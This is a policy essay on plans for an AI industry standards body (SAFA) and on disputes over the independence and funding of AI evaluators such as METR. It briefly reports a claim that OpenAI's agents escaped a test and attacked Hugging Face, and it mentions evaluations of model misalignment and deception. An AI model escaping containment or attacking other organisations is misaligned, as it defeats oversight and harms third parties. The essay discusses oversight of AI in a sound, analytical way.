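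The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. The Chinese financial journalist 李, who gives the fullest public account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since David Sacks, who still advised Trump, had already complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models, and opposition from two famous chief executives would have strengthened his side.

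Zuckerberg and Huang had commercial reasons to object, since Meta competes with the companies behind the plan and Nvidia would sell fewer chips during a slowdown. They may also have thought the regulation was a bad idea. As with the investors, their interests and any beliefs they held about progress would both have led them to object, so the episode is poor evidence of accelerationist influence.

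According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The companies had asked for a federal supervisor and the government declined to provide one, which complicates the accusation that they set out to escape supervision. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A day later OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

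### What SAFA would do

Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on anonymous sources. It reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

The plan gives SAFA four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific requirements, and set qualifications for auditors. The third job could involve a lot of discretion. For example, a company that has promised to let outsiders test its models could keep that promise by giving them two days with a nearly finished version. A standard based on the same promise might require three weeks, the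 final version and a copy without its usual safeguards, which would make the test far more likely to find problems.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which the government's centre, CAISI, already does. Some of the group's members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the growing workload, and its budget of $10 million a year supports their doubt. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computers.

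Certifying auditors may give SAFA more power than any of its other jobs. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 must follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for catastrophic risks. If SAFA publishes the first usable set, auditors will probably adopt it. Three companies would then help determine, through a private document, what it takes to comply with a state law, without having to lobby legislators.

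### Who counts as frontier

SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that the organisers do not expect Meta and many open-model developers to be in the first round, although their models could come under the standards later if they become capable enough. The membership rules were still undecided.

Suppose SAFA used a hacking test on which the founders' models scored 80 out of 100 and a rival's open model scored 65. A threshold of 70 would exempt the rival from the rules but perhaps also deny it a vote on them, while a threshold of 60 would subject it to tests its competitors had designed. Either choice could help the founders, and either could be right, depending on how dangerous a model that scores 65 is.

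Hassabis would let the standards body set the threshold using regularly updated benchmarks, and would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below it. Thomas would start with models trained using 10²⁶ operations or more, and make the supervising agency responsible for changing that threshold, because established companies have an interest in where it falls. SAFA has no supervising agency, so under its present plan the founders' organisation would set the threshold.

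### FINRA without the SEC

The companies based SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. If a broker recommends unsuitable investments, FINRA can investigate and can fine the broker or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA is private and its members pay for it, but the SEC has to approve its rules and can rewrite them.

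| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for stockbroking firms | Undecided |
| Money | Member firms | No published details |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | No published details |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Enforcement | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No published details |

FINRA's public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. They narrowly outnumber the industry's governors. If all ten industry governors voted together, they would need only two more votes for a majority. Thomas would copy this arrangement and also require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This would keep out people whom either side considers extreme. It would also let the sitting governors help choose their successors,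 which is how the trustees of the accounting standards board ended up with members who nearly always agreed.

SAFA's lack of a supervisor also affects enforcement. Thomas argues that companies in a self-regulatory organisation want their rivals examined, because each rule costs some firms more than others. But the producers on Hollywood's jury had reason to be lenient with their rivals. FINRA avoids this partly because it uses professional staff and partly because the SEC can act if FINRA does not. SAFA could hire professional staff too, but it would have no supervisor to step in if they were lenient with a founder.

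SAFA might be able to punish outsiders without legal powers. The Hays Office could keep a film out of the best cinemas because its members owned them. Google runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and if big cloud companies stopped hosting models that lacked SAFA's approval, the voluntary standard would become compulsory for many smaller developers. Nobody has reported such a plan, and it would invite an antitrust suit.

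### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Trump announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

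Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. Zuckerberg had opposed the draft order, but at the meeting he spoke in favour of several layers of auditing, presumably because a company can accept an audit that it has volunteered for and can stop. The magazine also says that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

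The Accord could make SAFA more important, because companies that have promised external audits need someone to define a proper audit. But SAFA could become unnecessary if six companies and the White House agree on audit rules without it. The government had endorsed self-regulation for the whole industry before the three founders opened their organisation.

### The names on the list

The Information's sources named several candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. According to 李, some had not been formally approached, and it was unclear how many were still under active consideration. The list therefore reflects the organisers' thinking in September and doesn't show who will run SAFA.

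Possible candidates for the leadership posts included Sriram Krishnan, the Trump adviser who had come from Andreessen Horowitz; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor who hosts a podcast with Sacks and two others. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

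This list looks more like an attempt to reassure several audiences than the work of a single movement. It has a Trump official for the White House, a Biden official for the Democrats and respected technical people for the safety researchers. Companies that expect the government to change hands have an obvious reason to choose people this way.

People on a mixed list can still have different jobs. A chief executive persuades politicians and raises money, while a scientific adviser helps decide which dangers to test for and what counts as passing. If the advisers came from one community, its assumptions could shape the tests even though the people at the top held quite different views. Barnes and Christiano would not be fully independent of each other, because METR began as a project of the research group Christiano founded. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises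 CAISI. Under a rule like FINRA's, his tie to OpenAI would probably disqualify him from a public seat, whatever his philosophy.

On the other hand, few people know how to test whether a model can deceive its developers, and these two are among the best known. Hassabis had already proposed such tests without their involvement. Their appointment would be consistent with either the movement entering SAFA or SAFA wanting competent people. Krishnan's would be ambiguous too, since someone who thinks most AI regulation does harm might take the job to keep the standards weak, or because private standards seemed the best way to avoid a government regulator. The appointments will be easier to interpret once there are draft standards to compare with the rules the companies already followed.

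### The cartel objection

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including standards bodies. Courts usually tolerate a standards body if it makes products safer or helps them work together, but are much less tolerant if members use it to fix prices, cut output or keep rivals out.

Critics can cite many historical examples. The New York Stock Exchange was a self-regulator, and its members charged fixed commissions until the SEC ended the practice in 1975. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic pipe in its model building code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. This broke none of the association's rules, and anyone could have joined and voted. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest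 of the steel companies could not claim immunity from antitrust law just because governments often adopted the association's code.

Coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis wanted a standards body to be able to do, would be SAFA's greatest legal risk. Three competitors that agree to delay their products are restricting output, even if they do it to prevent a catastrophe. Agreeing on how to test for a cyberattack carries much less legal risk. Thomas proposes a law with an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until Congress passes one, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with similar protection. SAFA's founders had neither the law nor such an agreement when they chose to go ahead without the government, so they may have to leave slowdowns out of its charter.

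In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission had already ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. A year later, FTC staff warned in a report that such deals could give a large technology company access to an AI developer's sensitive technical and business information. The inquiry dealt with investments, not safety standards, but it is relevant to SAFA because Google owns part of Anthropic. Two of the three founders are therefore not fully independent of each other, and a rule of one vote per company would not account for this. Thomas relies on a majority of independent governors to stop companies with shared ownership from controlling the board as a bloc.

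Supporters of SAFA can reply that cartels normally make life easier for their members, while SAFA would add tests, delays and audits. That is a good reply if the standards turn out to be stricter than the founders' current practice. If the standards only describe that practice, the extra burden falls on everyone else.

### Open models

Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. Once a developer has published an open model, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. A rule requiring every frontier developer to be able to suspend access within 24 hours would sound neutral but exclude all open-model developers.

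But because nobody can recall an open model, there is also good reason to test it thoroughly before release. If a closed model turns out to help people make a pathogen, its developer can switch it off the same day. A standards body that ignored this difference would favour open models and put the public at risk. Hassabis proposed applying the tests to open and closed models alike and putting open-source representatives on the board. Thomas would keep companies that deploy open models out of the self-regulatory organisation and have the government set their rules directly. That would stop competitors from writing the rules, but it would also deny those companies a vote, and it requires a government supervisor.

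A fair test would be whether each requirement specifies the harm it is meant to prevent and allows more than one way to prevent it. An open-model developer that cannot suspend access might instead remove dangerous biological data before training. If SAFA refused to consider such alternatives without giving a reason, the complaint about barriers would be hard to rebut.

### A substitute for law

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, makes the broadest objection. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, a Roosevelt Institute essay published the day before the report on SAFA, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can do a limited job but cannot replace public oversight. He also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. Stan reports that Bill Gates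 had also said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

FINRA's history partly supports Steele. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how Congress found gaps in the self-regulators' work and expanded the SEC's power over them in 1975. Cato worries that government gradually takes over private regulators. Someone with Steele's views would conclude instead that stockbrokers' self-regulation became credible only when a government agency could overrule it. Either reading suggests that SAFA may not stay as its founders design it.

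The usual defence of a FINRA for AI is practical. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, member fees can pay for evaluators and equipment without annual appropriations, and a private body can update its benchmarks faster than an agency, while the government keeps the final say over what becomes binding. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* answers the worry about capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, which a self-regulator would replace with a formal process that gives outsiders a role. Both arguments assume a supervisor, so they support the plan that stalled much better than the one that replaced it.

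A better argument for SAFA as it stands is that without it there may be nothing in its place. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, because the Supreme Court has weakened federal agencies and policy changes with each president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Court let the president fire the heads of nearly all independent agencies. Thomas and Gadinis both conclude that a private board could resist political pressure better than any agency now can. Such a board could also resist voters, which is an advantage only when its decisions are right.

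An industry's own rules can delay government regulation. The film studios adopted their Code largely to keep censors away, and federal censorship never came. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. SAFA may not delay legislation for long, since several members of Congress have proposed bills on frontier models. But legislators will find it easier to postpone a difficult vote if they can point to a standards authority with an impressive board.

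### Who should pay for the standards

Most of these objections concern money. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated. They doubt that a majority of public governors is enough protection, because such boards can undergo "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

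The proposed solution separates three jobs. A body funded only by neutral, non-industry money would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations, perhaps with RAND contributing expertise in national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology in civil rights. The companies would also have to commit both money and model access in a single multi-year agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

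This is the most carefully designed of the proposals to prevent industry capture, but it could increase the risk of ideological capture. One likely source of non-industry money is Coefficient Giving, which has already funded RAND. A specifications body that refused company money and accepted foundation money might end up with one dominant funder whose views on AI risk are well known. Government money would avoid this, but Congress and the president could cut it.

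Gadinis points to accounting as a possible solution. In 2001 the international accounting board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Its members gave up their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. The American board has a similar structure, but its members still came to share a theory of accounting. Separating funding from standard-setting makes it harder to buy a rule, but it does not stop a selection committee from favoring people who agree with it.

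Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single AI developer or foundation could then threaten to stop paying. This seems the best funding idea for resisting both kinds of capture, but it needs an act of Congress.

### Evidence to look for in SAFA's records

SAFA's charter will be the first thing to check. If it gives every founder a veto over new standards, that would be strong evidence that the founders meant to keep control. A fixed list of risks that matched one movement's priorities, with no procedure for adding others, would raise suspicion of ideological capture. So would a clause that forbade SAFA ever to recommend delaying a model, though suspicion would fall on different people. Investigators would need to know who asked for each clause and how it was originally worded, which they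 can learn only if SAFA keeps and publishes its drafts.

Votes will be useful evidence about capture if SAFA records them by name. If governors from the founding companies consistently outvoted smaller members on the threshold for frontier models, that would suggest industry capture. Ideological capture would be harder to see, because the public governors might have no ties to any company. One sign would be that a shared funder or former employer predicts their votes better than the category of seat they hold, across largely unrelated questions. If the board always agreed, its votes would provide no such evidence, and researchers would have to examine whom the nominating committee turned down.

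The budget may give the plainest evidence of capture. If SAFA spent $30 million a year and the founders split the cost equally, each would be paying for ten engineers at Thomas's rate. If contributions were annual, a founder could threaten to withdraw its share just before a vote on its model. A cut that followed an unfavourable test would be about as close to proof as outsiders are likely to get. A foundation grant that paid for only one kind of test would deserve the same scrutiny, as would founders' employees who helped write the rules for their own companies' products while on loan to SAFA.

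Even with this evidence, the public might be better off with SAFA than without it. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture. Tests somewhat biased towards the founders could catch dangers that would otherwise go unnoticed, particularly while no federal law requires any tests. The capture would become strong if SAFA displaced something better, for instance if Congress dropped compulsory audits or a state repealed its reporting rules because the industry had its own standards. Legislators usually give their reasons in public, so outsiders could check for this even if SAFA published nothing.

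## METR and the dispute over independent evaluators

SAFA would set qualifications for auditors of AI companies, but some companies already let outsiders examine their models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the best known of these third-party evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give such groups nearly the same access as its own staff. Within days, critics on the right objected that METR belonged to the effective altruism movement. Other critics say that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to restrain them.

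### What METR does and who pays for it

METR split off from Paul Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center, at the end of 2023. Its staff study whether companies could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves. Its best-known measure is the length of task that an agent can finish half of the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. METR also reviews companies' reports on their own risks and investigates incidents.

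METR has tested AI models and has also influenced the rules for them. It developed an early version of the idea that a company should plan stronger safeguards for when its models reach measured levels of ability. Many companies adopted policies based on this idea, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. METR also advises the European AI Office under a contract and has commented on NIST's drafts. A movement that controlled METR would therefore gain some influence over what regulators require.

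METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED, and its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both organisations have close ties to effective altruism, and much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, donors had committed about $71 million in six months, seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre.

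METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It used to be less strict. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual laboratory employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's summary of its current rule does not mention former employees who kept their shares or foundations that own stock in an AI company.

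The companies let METR use their models free of charge, which METR calls significant support. Donors could cover the cost of that use, but they could not buy early access to an unreleased model. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore hurt it more by denying it access to the next model than a donor could by withholding money.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI development should slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under his three-step plan, each company would take in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

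The evaluators, "such as METR", would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In November, he proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside other frontier companies too (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

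Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR had moved into Anthropic, with company equipment and desks. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

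The comparison with banking is imperfect because Anthropic could end this arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain the company for this reason, and adds that it has too few staff. A law of the kind Amodei later proposed could fix the first problem, but until Congress passes one, the evaluators depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

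Anthropic has also hired and is paying the consulting firm Accenture. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic.

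Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in larger, established industries. Charging companies gives an evaluator a reason to please them. Evaluators that refuse company money need donors, and many of the willing donors in this field have links to effective altruism.

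### The case against METR

The New York Post attacked METR three days after Amodei's proposal. In *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, Barrabi (2026) wrote that METR's roots led directly to key figures in effective altruism and that its people believed in open borders. The article also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto entrepreneur, who was once a prominent effective altruist and an early investor in Anthropic.

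The claim about METR's roots is correct. Besides Christiano's role, its technical staff include Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy. But Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic, not METR, and his bankrupt company's estate sold the shares in 2024. Barrabi also describes effective altruism as a belief that technology can solve all the world's problems, which is much closer to Andreessen's manifesto than to effective altruism. Someone's opinion on immigration has no obvious bearing on whether they can test an AI agent.

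Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) places METR in a network of experts, donors and journalists who, it says, are moving from policing social media to policing AI. Its evidence about METR includes the open-borders view it attributes to METR's chief executive and a link to RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) confirms the link, a shared grant under which RAND worked mainly on the misuse of AI and METR on what AI agents can do by themselves. The foundation objects that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. RAND's money from Open Philanthropy would be more relevant to a charge of ideological capture.

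The most serious claim about money came from Bass (2026), a commentator on X, who said METR could not afford to damage Anthropic and was in effect on its payroll. Bass valued the Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz had moved to his foundation, Good Ventures, at more than $7.7 billion, about 15 times their value in early 2025.

METR's published list of funders does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", and pooled funds such as Longview's do not disclose whose money they pass on. Bass could therefore be right that some of Moskovitz's money reaches METR. But a donor that owns shares in Anthropic is distinct from Anthropic, and "payroll" suggests that Anthropic itself pays METR, which METR's published statement contradicts.

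METR has itself disclosed more ordinary ties. In a passage that Gyges quotes, it says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some staff from AI labs. This is close to what Kwak called cultural capture. These ties could make METR's staff more alarmed about AI or more trusting of Anthropic, depending on which friends they listen to.

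### Who organised *Pacing the Frontier*

Another dispute concerns *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The letter had what its organisers called "organizational support" from two non-profits: Encode, which had sponsored California's frontier AI bills, and Guidelight AI Standards.

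In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Wang (2026) treats the letter as part of a premeditated campaign and says that 1,300 employees called on the government to slow AI down. The employees asked Washington to help develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Someone can support developing such tools without wanting to slow AI down now.

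Wang has good evidence about Guidelight's chief executive, Page Hedley. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes Guidelight's own biography of Hedley, which confirms the Longview job and adds earlier work at OpenAI and at CSET, the think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy.

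The evidence about Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is much weaker. Wang says Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and calls its founder an effective altruist. But the institute promotes technological progress and belongs to a different intellectual movement. Adler's years at OpenAI better explain why he worries about AI. Wang also notes that Adler donated to a super PAC in the Public First network, which Wang describes as primarily funded by Anthropic. But Anthropic's announced gift was only a quarter of what the network's parent organisation said it had raised by June.

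Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also helps fund METR. But Encode also has allies well outside the movement, and has signed a statement on AI, published by the Economic Policy Institute, alongside the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. It is also unlikely to be acting on Anthropic's behalf, since its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, published nine criticisms of the company in October, which Mowshowitz reproduces. They include Anthropic's heavy spending on automating AI research and its decision to drop unilateral promises to slow down if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of these matters better, but argued that its costly safety decisions outweighed them.

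It is unclear who wrote the letter. "Organizational support" could mean drafting it, or only running the website and verifying signatories' employers. The difference matters for a charge of capture, because an organisation that wrote the request would have had much more influence than one that only collected signatures.

### What the signatures show

On its first day the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

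| Employer | Signatories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies. It is hard to explain this support as the work of two small non-profits, because Hedley and Calvin could help to organise senior scientists at rival companies but could not make them sign.

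The signatures don't show that most employees of these companies agree, because the signatories were self-selected and almost half came from Anthropic, although Google is far larger. They also don't show support for an immediate pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later.

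Signing also involved little risk or commitment for many people. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and the request placed no duty on any company. A signature on a letter that an employer opposed would be stronger evidence of what the signer believed. The anonymous signatories may have thought they were taking a risk, but readers would have learned more from their names.

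Companies also had commercial reasons to support the idea. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Karpf, who has studied political advocacy for years, would rather have someone other than the companies set the pace, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

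### How much a tie can show

In nearly all of these investigations, the writer cites a former job, a grant or a conference talk that connects a person to effective altruism, and leaves readers to infer that the movement directed what the person did. Such a tie is weaker evidence of that when similar ties are common among everyone who could have done the same work.

Suppose that 40 per cent of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models had some link to effective altruism. The figure is invented, but not absurd for a small field that the movement's donors helped to build. If a company chose five evaluators at random, the chance that none had a link would be about 8 per cent (0.6⁵).

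| Evaluators with a link, out of five | Chance if the choice was random |
| --- | --- |
| At least one | 92% |
| At least two | 66% |
| At least three | 32% |
| At least four | 9% |
| All five | 1% |

Finding one linked evaluator is therefore almost no evidence that anyone chose the panel for its beliefs, though five would be a good reason to ask how the company made its choice.

The result also depends on what counts as a link. If one conference talk is enough, the share of linked people might be 70 per cent, and a random panel would include at least one of them 99.8 per cent of the time. If only a current job or grant counts, the share might be 10 per cent and the chance 41 per cent. People who know the field well disagree about what counts. In one online exchange, someone involved in hiring at METR said that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full time on technical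 AI safety. A critic recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could have been right, because people can be around the field for years without working full time on technical safety.

Critics could answer that the 40 per cent is the problem. If one movement's donors paid for much of the training and research in a field, even choosing panel members at random would give them influence. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues made this argument about AI safety, and the calculation does not refute it. But the evidence for it would be in years of grants and fellowships, and a list of one panel's members' former employers adds little.

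The same method would implicate the critics. News Corp, which owns the New York Post, licenses its articles to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, co-founded the Stanford Review. Mike Benz, a State Department official in Trump's first administration, runs the Foundation for Freedom Online. None of this shows that their articles are wrong, or that anyone told them what to write.

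### Altered findings, excluded experts and tied grants

Better evidence would show that a tie affected an evaluator's work, most clearly that the evaluator changed a finding to please a donor or a company. METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a partial test, because METR discloses how much control Anthropic had over each text.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they adjusted some wording and methods after its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

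METR published its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. METR would probably have kept quiet about the threshold if Anthropic controlled it, and would have been unlikely to call the risk low if it were determined to spread alarm.

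Anthropic had more control over the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to that review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Three weeks earlier it had announced that only narrow categories could be redacted, though the two descriptions may refer to different agreements. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

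That is a plausible reason, and METR had reported two security incidents of its own that August, although it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check how it got from the evidence to those conclusions and have to trust its judgement. This makes METR's independence more important, but the redactions also make that independence harder for the public to test.

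A second kind of evidence would be a record of qualified people whom a company or evaluator turned away for lacking ties to the movement or rejecting its views. Anthropic's choices are some evidence against such exclusion, since Accenture has no obvious connection with effective altruism and Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Who first ran a test matters less if another group can repeat it.

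Grants could provide the third kind of evidence. A grant agreement that made the next payment depend on finding a high level of risk would be nearly conclusive, and a donor reading drafts before publication would be cause for suspicion. No public grant to METR is known to contain such a payment condition. Donors may not need one if they can fund people who already agree with them, so it would help to know whom they refused to fund.

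### The evaluators' own standard

METR also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that has written a standard for itself, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. If a regulator or SAFA adopted AEF-1, evaluators would have written the rule used to judge their own independence.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check does not cover people who recently left the company they are evaluating, have consulted for it, or are waiting to hear about a job there. Evaluators must disclose any ownership stake that a competitor of the company holds in them, but the standard does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing access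 for future evaluations.

These criticisms are more useful than the search for former effective altruists because each one suggests a rule that a standard could include. For example, a standard could require a two-year gap after leaving a company, or make evaluators publish their largest donors' holdings in AI firms. Financial auditors already follow similar rules. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

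METR's policy is to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. That is a sensible question, but METR's staff have to guess the outsider's answer. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that investors in BP and Shell had funded the charities that inspected oil companies. Most people would be suspicious. The comparison leaves out that many of METR's donors give because they think AI may be extremely dangerous, though they could still lose a lot of money if regulators agreed with them.

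### Too close to restrain the companies

Williams (2026) makes the opposite charge, starting from those investments. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Williams argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

The financial ties to Anthropic are large. If Bass's valuation is right, a 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $77 million on paper, more than METR raised in the six months to August. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried also invested early. The personal ties are close too, since Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic. A movement with this much at stake might find it hard to support a law that would stop Anthropic from building its next model.

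On 18 November 2026, the day before Williams's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

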